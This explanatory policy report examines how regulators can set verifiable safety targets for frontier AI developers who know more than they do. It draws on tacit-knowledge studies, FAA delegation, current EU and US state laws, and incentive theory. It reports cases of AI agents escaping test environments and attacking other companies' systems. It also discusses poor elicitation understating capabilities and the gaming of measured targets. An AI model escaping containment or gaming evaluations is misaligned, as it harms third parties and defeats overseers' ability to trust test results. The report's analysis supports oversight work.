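# Setting verifiable safety targets for AI developers who know more about their systems than regulators

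## What does the developer know that the regulator does not?

A safety target for an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a condition that the system or its developer must meet, with a criterion for deciding whether it does. A target might require a model to refuse a given share of requests for help with building a weapon, or a company to keep the chance of a catastrophe below some level. Aviation regulators have used such targets for decades, and governments have begun to write them for AI. One difficulty, as in aviation, is that the company that builds a system knows far more about it than the officials who must decide whether it is safe enough.

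This report is about frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws differ on which companies qualify. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) counts only organisations that design and train complete systems, which were a handful of private firms at the time, and excludes businesses that build products on someone else's model. The regulator is the public body that sets the safety target and can act when a developer misses it. An outside evaluator, which can be a private or public organisation, may also test the system or review the developer's evidence, usually with the developer's permission and help.

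A target is verifiable if someone other than the developer can check it, at a known error rate and a feasible cost. The check should also be unbiased, meaning that neither the people who chose the test or supplied the system nor the system itself has skewed the result toward a pass or a fail. A target can be verifiable even if the check is biased. For example, anyone can rerun a public set of a hundred questions and confirm the score, but if the developer picked the questions, the score may make the system look safer than it is.

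Economists use the term "agency problem" for the imbalance of knowledge between an overseer and the party it oversees. Howell (2024), in *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?*, treats it as a constraint on every kind of regulation. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that a regulator who cannot assess how risky a system is may be too strict or too lax.

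### Four gaps

The simplest form of the imbalance is hidden information, meaning facts that the developer has and the regulator lacks. Suppose a company's own biologists find that a new model can correct a novice's mistakes in laboratory work with a dangerous virus, but the company's report to the regulator gives only the model's average score on a biology quiz. A duty to hand over documents can close this gap if it covers the document that records the finding and somebody at the regulator can understand it. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) stresses that disclosure is effective only where an agency has the expertise to identify and verify the relevant information.

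Hidden action is effort, or a shortcut, that the regulator cannot observe. Two companies may submit similar reports of a month spent trying to get round a model's safeguards, even though one had skilled attackers work the whole month and the other had a junior team rerun last year's script and stop at the first clean result. Logs and staffing records give the regulator some help in telling the companies apart, but they are better evidence of hours than of diligence, and the developer writes them.

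Tacit knowledge is skill or judgement that people use but cannot fully put into words. An engineer who has worked with a model for months may get it to finish a task that it fails for an outside evaluator with the same access and manual. A regulator cannot obtain this skill by ordering the developer to produce documents, because no document contains it.

Some facts about a system are not yet known to anyone. Months after a release, users may discover a way of phrasing requests that defeats a safeguard, and the developer could not have disclosed a flaw it had not found. Askell and colleagues expect safety to be very hard to measure even for people who understand a system's technical details, since nobody can list all the inputs a model might receive. Howell uses the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, which people can quantify, and uncertainty, which they cannot, and argues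 that AI rules in Europe and the United States assume risk while developers themselves are still learning what their systems can do. Requiring developers to search for unknown problems and report what they find can help, whereas requiring them to hand over documents cannot reveal what they have yet to discover.

One of these gaps can turn into another. Once a developer looks into an open question, the answer becomes hidden information. A developer that expects an unwelcome answer has a reason not to look, and its decision not to look is a hidden action. A regulator that can demand only existing documents therefore gives developers a mild incentive to avoid creating some documents.

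### Knowledge that does not fit in a document

The physical chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of tacit knowledge, summing it up as the claim that we know more than we can tell. For example, a person can pick out a familiar face in a crowd without being able to explain how. The sociologist Harry Collins showed that the claim also holds for laboratory equipment, which makes it more relevant to regulators.

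*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) describes the spread of a new gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and he later interviewed staff at five in North America. The laser was small and fairly cheap, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Several people had tried to build one from written sources alone, but nobody he spoke to had succeeded. Laboratories learned to build it through visits, telephone calls and staff transfers, often after repeated failures.

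Part of the reason was that some scientists answered every question a visitor asked but volunteered nothing, so they seemed open, but the visitor went home without the details he had not known to ask for. A developer can easily do the same with a regulator's questionnaire. But Collins also found that the laboratories with working lasers did not themselves know which details mattered. One design depended on the inductance of a transformer, which its builders had thought insignificant. For another, the source laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One laboratory could not manage this. Another filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Even honest experts can therefore omit essential details and insist on unnecessary ones.

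In Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, a later study of physicists, the term covers whatever scientists can pass on by personal contact but cannot, or did not, set out in formulae, diagrams or instructions. He sorts it into five kinds:

- tricks that the expert conceals, or that a journal has no room for;
- details that the expert does not think to mention and the learner does not think to ask about;
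- things that one can show or point to but not describe;
- habits whose importance the expert has not recognised;
- abilities like speaking one's native language, which people exercise without knowing how.

Tricks that a developer deliberately conceals are a form of hidden information, and the regulator can obtain them through a legal duty to disclose. People learn the other kinds of knowledge by watching each other work.

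The case behind this list concerned the quality factor of sapphire, a measure of how long a crystal rings after being struck. For about twenty years, a Moscow group had reported values of up to 400 million, and no Western laboratory had measured more than about 50 million. Physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Russian colleague then spent a week in Glasgow, but neither visit produced a high reading. The Glasgow team then tried twenty ways of hanging a crystal the Russian had left behind, without success. He then told them the crystal was not as good as he had said. They still believed him, because they had watched him work. On his next visit, in June 1999, they measured more than 100 million.

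The significance of such expertise is open to dispute, and Nature's *A little knowledge* (2014), an editorial that retells the sapphire story, calls it moot. Collins himself describes how it shrinks when scientists learn to state what they once did by habit, or when someone packages the method so that a novice can run it. But he argues that new experiments keep passing through a stage before this happens. Frontier AI seems to stay near that stage, because a new model can make last year's testing habits obsolete, though this is an inference from work on lasers and crystals.

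If that inference is right, tacit knowledge takes at least three forms in AI development. The first is skill in elicitation, which means choosing the prompts, tools, extra training and number of attempts that get a model to show its full ability in a test. The second is a sense of which results are artefacts. Someone who has read thousands of a model's answers may suspect at a glance that a fault in the marking caused a jump in the score, but may struggle to tell an outsider what looked wrong. The third is the memory of failures seen in training, such as an odd behaviour that vanished after a change of data and that nobody wrote up because the fix worked. This third form is the least tacit, and a regulator could recover a good part of it by interviewing staff or requiring a log of failures as they occur.

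In the sapphire measurements, a badly hung crystal leaks energy, so poor technique produces low readings and hardly ever high ones. Poor elicitation likewise makes a model look less capable than it is, and when the target is the absence of a dangerous ability, a low result counts as a pass.

If contact transfers knowledge that documents cannot, it matters who the contact is with. Collins's 1985 book *Changing Order*, quoted on the web page *Collins*, adds that no scientist built the laser when the informant was a "middle man". Outside evaluators who deal only with a company's policy staff are in much the same position as those scientists. Hiring a former employee helps, but perhaps only for a while. Taber's (2013) review of Collins's later work explains that Collins came to believe an important part of tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and a person who leaves the community stops keeping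 up with it.

### Judging the engineers instead of the machine

A regulator that cannot acquire the developer's knowledge might still find out whom to trust. In *Watching the Watchmaker* (2009) and *Trust and technology* (2010), the sociologist John Downer examines how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new airliner designs, and argues that aviation already works this way.

Downer starts with a seemingly simple test in which engineers fire birds from a cannon into a running engine. The FAA sets the speed at 200 knots. Critics object that aircraft are allowed to fly at 250 knots at the altitudes where they meet birds. The FAA replies that a faster bird would stress the fan blades less, because of how the blades slice it, but the pilots' association doubts that anyone has proved this. Choosing the speed therefore requires a judgement about materials, statistics and birds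 that few people are equipped to make, and this is only one of very many tests. Downer reports that insiders widely accept that an aircraft could pass all of them and still be unsafe to fly.

The FAA delegates most of its certification work to people who have the knowledge it lacks. It deputises engineers employed by the manufacturer, usually with 15 to 20 years of experience, to oversee tests and check designs on its behalf. Between 1980 and 1992 the number of these designees grew by 330 percent while the FAA's certification staff grew by 31 percent, so the ratio of designees to staff rose from about 3 to 1 to 11 to 1. In 1993 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, estimated that 90 to 95 percent of regulatory activity was delegated. According to Downer, the FAA's remaining job is to judge whether the engineers are diligent and honest, and whether their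 colleagues have doubts about them. He calls this second-order regulation, which replaces a technical problem the regulator cannot solve with a social problem it has some chance of solving.

The obvious worry is that the designees work for the company they are checking. Official inquiries have mostly dismissed it because manufacturers also want safe aircraft. Downer sees merit in this argument, since a run of DC-10 accidents in the 1970s and 1980s ruined the aircraft's reputation and eventually led to the disappearance of its maker. But he notes that manufacturers also risk the company's survival on new designs, and that nobody would need certification if the interests were really the same.

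Boeing's 737 MAX severely tested the arrangement. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people, after new flight-control software called MCAS pushed the nose down. The FAA had already given Boeing more authority to approve safety assessments, following a 2009 process change described in AirInsight's *Another Issue for MAX?* (2019). The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 47 employees, according to World of Aviation. An international panel chartered by the FAA published its findings in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). According to AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval*, the panel found that Boeing's description of MCAS lacked full details of when the software activated and how strongly it could push the nose down. Insurance Journal (2019) reports that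 the panel also found that the FAA had assigned too few specialists, who knew too little about the system, and that Boeing had put "undue pressures" on some of the employees who held FAA authority.

These findings partly contradict Downer's account and partly support it. An engineer could have written down on one page when MCAS activates and with what force, so this was not tacit knowledge. The failure was largely one of hidden information, and a complete description might well have prevented it if enough competent people had read it. A regulator can also judge the machine itself if it examines it closely enough. After the crashes, an aviation authority other than the FAA reviewed the entire flight control system in depth and drew its own conclusions, as its *B737 MAX Return to Service Report* explains. However, it knew where to start because investigators had already identified MCAS.

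Downer's account better describes what the FAA was relying on, which was trust in people. The pressure on those people was a hidden action that the FAA failed to detect in time. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general, in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021), concluded that Boeing and the FAA had both followed the established certification process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Boeing would therefore have met a target that only required it to follow the procedure.

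Applying the method to AI would be even harder. *Rational Accidents* (Downer, 2024) argues that the practices that make airliners reliable transfer poorly to other technologies. Second-order regulation needs engineers with long records and a settled community that knows their reputations. General-purpose AI has had only a few years to develop either.

### What the regulator can see

A regulator with authority over several companies has one advantage over a developer, because it can compare the companies' tests, incidents and explanations, while the developer knows little about its rivals' systems. Downer credits the FAA with this kind of broad view, since it hears gossip from across the industry through its designees. The FAA's staff could not design an airliner, but they understand enough to talk with the people who can and to notice when those people are uneasy.

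Collins's laser study also supports this, although he was not writing about regulation. Six of the seven British laboratories competed with one another, and eight of the fifteen possible pairs had not heard of each other's work on the laser. The seventh, a government defence laboratory, was the most advanced and had little to fear from the others, so it talked to them all and could have given any of them the full list. The laboratory that failed to machine its electrodes lost perhaps six months and £2,000 because it had not talked to a competitor. When Collins told the laboratories about one another, they still made no new contacts. A regulator in the government laboratory's position might know that a safeguard one AI company calls impractical is already in use at another.

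Governments also hold classified knowledge of threats. A developer that wants to know whether its model would help a terrorist group has to guess which step the group is stuck on, while an intelligence agency may have a better idea. The regulator benefits only if the agency shares this knowledge, and the regulator may then be unable to tell the developer why a particular test matters. This knowledge helps a regulator decide which abilities to test for and how much risk to accept, but to find out whether a given model has those abilities, the regulator still needs access to the model and people who know how to test it.

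## What forms can a safety target take, and which do current AI rules use?

A regulator writing a safety target can specify means, which are the steps a developer must take, or ends, which are the results it must reach. The regulator can also address one link in the chain of causes that leads to harm, or the whole problem. The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the government, combined these two choices in a grid in their 2018 report *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*. The grid follows the work of Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania. Rules about a single link are "micro" and rules about the whole problem are "macro", which gives four types. For an oil pipeline that might leak, they could look like this:

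| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| **One link** | Micro-means: coat the pipe with a named material to prevent rust | Micro-ends: the pipe must hold a set pressure in a test |
| **Whole problem** | Macro-means: run a programme to find and manage every risk of a leak | Macro-ends: do not let the pipeline harm people or the environment |

Regulators have long called these types prescriptive, performance-based, management-based and general-duty rules, but they use the names loosely. Officials often call both a pipeline pressure test and a risk-management programme "performance-based" because both leave the operator some freedom, although only the pressure test measures whether the pipe is strong.

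Micro rules tend to be detailed targets, which are specific enough that checking whether a developer complies takes little judgement. Macro rules tend to be general targets, which state a goal or duty and leave more to interpretation. But a macro rule can contain a number. For example, in 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of accidental death that an average person near a plant already faces.

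In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Coglianese and the political scientist David Lazer argued that macro-means rules suit industries where companies differ a lot and regulators find their results hard to measure. Safety results in frontier AI are clearly hard to measure, because catastrophes are rare and waiting for several to learn which developers are careful would be too dangerous. The companies differ less, since the few frontier developers use broadly similar methods, but those methods change so quickly that a rule based on this year's might not fit next year's.

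### A target for cyberattacks, written four ways

Suppose a regulator wants to stop AI models from helping people carry out cyberattacks. For a model to contribute to an attack, someone must get access to it and ask for help, the model must give help that works, the attacker must use that help against a system with an unrepaired flaw, and the attack must do damage. The regulator can address any or all of these steps.

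A micro-means target might read: "The developer must screen every request with an automatic filter, block requests for code that exploits a software flaw, and verify the identity of any user who wants the filter switched off." To write this, the regulator must know that such filters work, what they should block, and who has a legitimate reason to request exploit code, since security staff write such code to test their own systems. An inspector can easily confirm that the filter is running. But an attacker may get past it by splitting a request into harmless-looking parts, and the developer would still have complied. If someone invents a better safeguard, the regulator has to rewrite the rule.

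A micro-ends target might read: "The model must give usable help with no more than 1 percent of a set of 1,000 attack requests, including disguised ones." The developer can choose between a filter, extra training and removing dangerous material from the training data. But the regulator needs a set of requests that resembles what real attackers ask, a standard for "usable help", and a reason to think that 1 percent is low enough. The 1 percent limit is harder to justify than it looks, because if the model failed at random on 1 percent of attempts, an attacker who tried a hundred times would have about a 63 percent chance of getting help at least once.

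A macro-means target might read: "The developer must identify the ways its models could contribute to serious cyberattacks, decide how to test for each and what result will trigger extra safeguards, write this down in a plan, and follow the plan." The regulator can write this without knowing much about any particular model, as long as it understands competent risk management. It needs to know more about the model later, to judge whether the plan is any good. A company can faithfully follow a weak plan, much as Boeing followed the certification process for the 737 MAX.

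A macro-ends target might prohibit a developer from releasing a model that materially increases the damage from cyberattacks. This gives the developer the most freedom. For example, the developer could give the makers of widely used software early access to the model so they can repair flaws before attackers find them, which no rule about filters or refusals would encourage. The regulator needs almost no technical knowledge to write this target, though it must decide how much damage is acceptable. Enforcing the target is much harder, because the regulator would have to estimate how many attacks would have happened without the model and show that the model caused the additional ones. If the regulator waits for an attack before doing this, the target protects the victims only to the extent that the threat of punishment had already made the developer careful.

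A regulator therefore needs the most technical knowledge before it writes a micro rule, but after it writes a macro rule. This is why macro rules appeal to a legislature that has to act quickly, whether or not anyone will know enough to enforce them later.

### Where the current rules fall

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced abilities such models have. The Act presumes a model has these abilities if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Article 55 requires the developer to test the model with state-of-the-art methods, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model adequately secure. These are mostly macro-means duties, and the Act does not state how far the developer must reduce the risk.

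The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, explains how a developer can meet these duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that refuses has to show the Commission that it complies in some other way. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Signatories must examine at least four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
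- loss of human control over the model;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people.

For each risk, the developer defines tiers, mainly by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond what the model has reached. The developer then decides, with a safety margin, whether the risk is acceptable, and commits not to go ahead if it is not. So the developer sets the acceptable level, but it must justify its choice to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

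The Code contains some micro-means rules, mostly about security. They include multi-factor authentication to keep outsiders from accessing a model's weights, the learned numbers needed to copy it. Even under these rules, a developer may substitute another measure that achieves the same purpose.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, according to a summary by the law firm ZwillGen. The heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must write, implement, comply with and publish a frontier AI framework, according to the state's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. In this document, the developer sets out which risks it tests for, at what thresholds it acts, and how. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises California's legislature,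 adds that the framework must cover governance, recognised risk-management standards, and procedures for identifying and mitigating major risks. The developer must state the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe, but the law lets it choose them.

An earlier version of SB 53 would have let California's Attorney General make rules. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the final version instead has the Department of Technology make recommendations to the legislature. If a developer's thresholds prove too lax, the state will probably need a new law to impose stricter ones.

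Like California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers to write and follow a framework. The version that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would also have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", which is a macro-ends target, but amendments in 2026 removed the prohibition. SB 53's predecessor, SB 1047, included a comparable prohibition, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024.

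Illinois's SB 315 takes the same approach. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois adds annual independent audits of compliance from 2028, according to a summary of the state laws by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie.

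At the federal level there is only a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes its four points. The companies promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do and how well they behave, outside assessments, a board-level committee to review reports on those controls, and enough power for their oversight staff to keep models from hacking into other systems. The last promise does specify a result, but it comes with no test of whether a company has kept it.

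| Rule | What the developer must do | Who sets the acceptable level of risk | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Assess and mitigate systemic risks; under the Code, proceed only if it judges them acceptable | The developer, which must justify the level to the AI Office | The AI Office, with some outside evaluation |
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and comply with it | The developer | The Attorney General, with no routine inspection |
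| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Publish a safety framework and comply with it | The developer | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the Attorney General |
| Illinois SB 315 | Publish a safety framework and comply with it | The developer | Independent auditors, from 2028 |
| White House accord | Keep internal controls and report on them to a board committee | The developer | Outside assessors and the company's own board |

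The penalties vary more than the duties. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $600 million. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The accord has no legal penalty, and Duball reports that President Trump called it "morally binding".

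### The numbers in the laws

None of these rules sets a numerical safety outcome. Their numbers determine which companies are covered, based on training computation and revenue, and set reporting deadlines and limits on fines. A developer could satisfy all of these numerical provisions whether or not its model is safe.

The closest thing to a numerical outcome is the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage, through one of several routes, such as help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. This definition sets how severe an event must be, but a complete target would also limit how likely the event may be, for example "less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an incident that kills more than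 50 people". SB 53 leaves that limit to the developer, which may choose not to express it as a probability.

Developers usually fill the gap with thresholds on what a model can do. For instance, a company might decide to add safeguards once a model can find and exploit an unknown flaw in well-protected software without human help. In terms of the grid, the law imposes a macro-means duty and the developer writes its own micro-ends targets. These targets may be quite detailed, and the EU Code's requirement for measurable tiers encourages this detail. But two companies can pick different thresholds for the same risk and both comply.

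Britain's House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee wants ministers to decide which risks society should accept, the government's AI Security Institute to supply the technical evidence, and a separate regulator to handle enforcement. Britain has no law that sets up this arrangement yet, and the institute tests models only with the companies' cooperation.

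### Why California trusted the developers first

The main argument for letting developers write their own targets is that others know too little about the technology. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls this problem an "evidence dilemma". Lawmakers who act before they understand a fast-changing technology may lock in rules that do not work, but serious harm may occur if they wait until they understand it.

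SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. The companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and requires them to publish their reasoning. Public bodies then check the companies' claims, and lawmakers learn from the results. This "trust but verify" approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote for Newsom after he vetoed SB 1047. AEI is more sceptical of regulation but similarly argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start, because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

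So far, SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law holds companies to their own commitments without any systematic way of checking them. The group said enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. ZwillGen notes that SB 53 lacks the annual outside audits that SB 1047 required. Singer and colleagues defend the approach but partly concede the point, writing that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and get enough information about serious incidents. Some of the people behind their report have since joined AI companies, including one of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who is now at Anthropic.

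An early test of enforcement came in November 2026, when the Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. In July, the company's AI agents had broken out of a test and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. The suit alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without the safeguards needed to protect the public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). The state sued about four months after the attack, and SB 53 had not assigned any official to check the safeguards beforehand.

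A developer's superior knowledge is a good reason to let it choose between a filter and extra training, or to ask it which tests are informative, but a much weaker reason to let it decide how much risk other people should bear. That decision depends on values as well as facts, and the developer gains from releasing the model while strangers bear much of the harm if it goes wrong. A regulator could set the level of risk itself and leave the means to the developer. To do so, it would need a measure of risk that both sides accept, and its lack of knowledge would again be a problem in agreeing on one.

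### California's plan to set the standards itself

By the autumn of 2026, Newsom had changed his mind about some of what he had vetoed. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that he ordered new recommendations in September, after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments and attacked other organisations' systems. The state's Government Operations Agency produced the resulting 85-page report, consulting the emergency services office and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich.

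Newsom presented the plan on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) gives its main proposal: the state, instead of the companies, should set baseline standards for all companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* explains that private organisations licensed by the state would turn the standards into test procedures and give officials their unredacted findings. The state could therefore write a fairly general standard and leave the detailed tests to specialists. The legislature would not have to write tests that soon go out of date, but the organisations writing them would decide much of what "safe enough" means in practice.

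Several of the other proposals are more specific than anything in SB 53. Developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down in an emergency, which is a testable micro-ends target. The state could order a shutdown if a company failed to act and officials had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model. The order would take effect immediately, and a court would review it afterwards. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and withdraw the order once the danger had passed.

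The plan would also let the state limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without human input. According to Wiblin in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, companies would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share that goes to AI systems doing AI research, and the state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable. This cap would be a micro-means rule with a numerical limit on what the developer does, rather than a threshold for which developers the law covers. It would not set a safety outcome, since a company could stay under the cap and still build a dangerous model in other ways. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI risk and strongly supports the plan, warns that the law would have to define AI research so that companies cannot avoid the cap by relabeling the work.

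Under the plan, companies would also have to prove that they comply, and a court could require that proof before they develop further models. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists other recommendations, including licensing auditors, with the state able to revoke the licences of those who lack independence or skill, and cutting the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

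The standards at the centre of the plan do not exist yet. The state would have to write them, drawing on national and international standards. It would then face a choice that SB 53 avoided, between stating an acceptable level of risk and leaving others to define "baseline standard". The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature, due back on 7 December, enacts them. Xavier Becerra, who succeeds Newsom as governor in January 2027, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. Wiblin points out that Becerra's statement welcoming the report also mentioned standards and independent verification, but did not mention the cap on recursive self-improvement. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. It could take effect sooner if the legislature passed it as an urgency measure, which requires a two-thirds vote, or in a special session.

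## How do detailed targets distort a developer's effort?

When a rule rewards a developer for one part of its safety work, the developer has a reason to take time and staff away from the parts the rule leaves out. The standard economic analysis of this problem is Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), which seeks to explain why an employer might pay a fixed wage even when it can measure output well and its workers respond strongly to bonuses. For example, a school that pays teachers by their pupils' test scores may get higher scores, but the teachers may spend less time encouraging curiosity and teaching clear writing if the test does not cover them.

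### The multitask model

In the model, a principal (here, the regulator) wants an agent (the developer) to work on two tasks. The regulator can measure effort on the first task, with random error that follows a bell curve, but cannot measure effort on the second. The developer's reward, which could be permission to release an AI model or the avoidance of a fine, rises in a straight line with the measured result. The developer dislikes risk and bears the cost of its own effort, and each extra unit of effort costs more than the last.

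The best reward for each unit of measured effort is then:

reward = (B₁ − k × B₂) / (1 + r × v × c)

B₁ and B₂ are how much the regulator gains from a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively. The number k is how much unmeasured effort the developer drops for each unit of measured effort it adds. In the denominator, r is how much the developer dislikes risk, v is the variance of the measurement error, and c is how quickly the cost of measured effort rises. A noisier test has a larger v and calls for a weaker reward, because the developer's reward depends more on luck.

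Suppose a unit of unmeasured work is worth twice as much as a unit of measured work, and the developer drops half a unit of unmeasured work for each unit of measured work it adds. The gain and the loss cancel out, so the best reward for measured work is zero, even if the test is perfectly accurate.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe an extreme case in which the agent cares only about its total effort, not how it is divided, and the product is worthless without some effort on the unmeasured task. Even a small reward for the measured task then leads the agent to put all its effort there, leaving the product worthless. A fixed wage is best in this case if the agent is willing to do some work without a bonus and will divide it as the principal asks.

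That last condition is hard to meet in AI. A developer has some reasons to do safety work that nobody rewards, including its reputation and the convictions of its staff. But it also has a third task, building and selling better models, which the market rewards heavily. If a regulator weakens the reward for passing safety tests, the developer may spend the freed hours on its next product instead of on unmeasured safety work. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that a principal can also encourage a task by reducing the rewards for whatever competes with it. A regulator could do this by delaying a release until the developer has finished its safety work, so that the developer gains nothing by rushing that work.

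### A hundred hours of safety work

A simple example shows how large the loss can be. Suppose a developer has 100 hours to divide between two kinds of safety work. The regulator can measure the first, which is training a model to refuse the requests in a published test, but not the second, which is searching for dangerous behaviour that nobody has thought to test for. Suppose also that the measured score equals the hours spent on the first kind, and that safety equals the square root of the product of the hours spent on each, so either kind of work is useless without the other.

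| Measured hours | Unmeasured hours | Measured score | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 90 | 10 | 90 | 30 |
| 110 | 10 | 110 | about 33 |
| 250 | 10 | 250 | 50 |

If the developer moves from an even split to 90 hours on the test and 10 on unmeasured work, the regulator sees the score rise by 80 percent while safety falls by 40 percent. Adding 20 hours barely improves safety if the developer spends them all on the test. With only 10 unmeasured hours, the developer would need 250 measured hours to restore the original level of safety.

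The size of the loss depends on how much the test leaves out. If measured work mattered nine times as much as unmeasured work (in the formula, measured hours to the power of 0.9 times unmeasured hours to the power of 0.1), the 90/10 split would give about 72, against 50 for the even split. In that case, the regulator would be right to push the developer toward the test. But the regulator would have to understand the unmeasured work to know which formula is closer to the truth, and the developer is the one that understands it.

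### Waiting times in England

From 2001, the British government gave each hospital trust in England a yearly rating of zero to three stars, and later rated ambulance services. The ratings depended heavily on a few targets, mostly for waiting times, and managers of trusts with no stars risked losing their jobs. Bevan and Hood (2006) examined the effects in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, using audits, inspections and evidence to Parliament.

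The reported share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent by the spring of 2004. Ambulance services were supposed to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Some reached only about 40 percent before the target counted toward their star ratings, but afterwards even the worst reached nearly 70 percent.

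An eye hospital in Bristol met its target for first appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Staff incident reports showed that 25 patients lost vision over two years as a result, and the true number was probably higher. This fits the multitask model, since new patients really did see a doctor sooner, but the hospital took that time from follow-up patients.

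Other reported improvements were only partly real. Inspectors found that about a third of ambulance services had "corrected" some response times to bring them under eight minutes. The services also decided for themselves which emergencies were life-threatening, and the share of calls they put in that category ranged from under 10 percent in some places to over 50 percent in others.

Even so, the targets seem to have done more good than these stories suggest. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2010), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, compared England with Scotland, which had no similar regime of ratings and sanctions. They found that the targets shortened waits without any apparent decline in other aspects of care. This finding is compatible with the Bristol case, because a national average can hide serious harm in one department. The researchers could also examine only recorded aspects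 of care, a limitation that would matter more in AI than in a health service that keeps records of deaths and readmissions.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

US regulators tested new cars for nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs, by running them on rollers in a laboratory through a fixed, published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen wrote software that detected the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves on rollers. The software turned the emission controls fully on during the test and weakened them on the road. Volkswagen later admitted that its engineers had realised they could not meet the new US limit with a diesel car that enough customers would buy.

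In 2014, engineers at West Virginia University published emissions measurements from cars driven on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and a Passat 5 to 20 times. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year before it admitted in September 2015 to using software that cheated emissions tests. The software was in about 11 million cars worldwide.

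Volkswagen and the Bristol eye hospital both faced a target that competed with something else they had to do, but the hospital shifted effort and Volkswagen cheated. One way to tell shifted effort from cheating is to see whether the result holds up when the same thing is measured without warning. An unannounced check in Bristol would have confirmed that new patients were getting prompt appointments, and an inspector would have had to measure follow-up waits to find the damage. An unannounced road test would have exposed Volkswagen's cheating at once, just as a check of the original call logs would have exposed the ambulance services' cheating.

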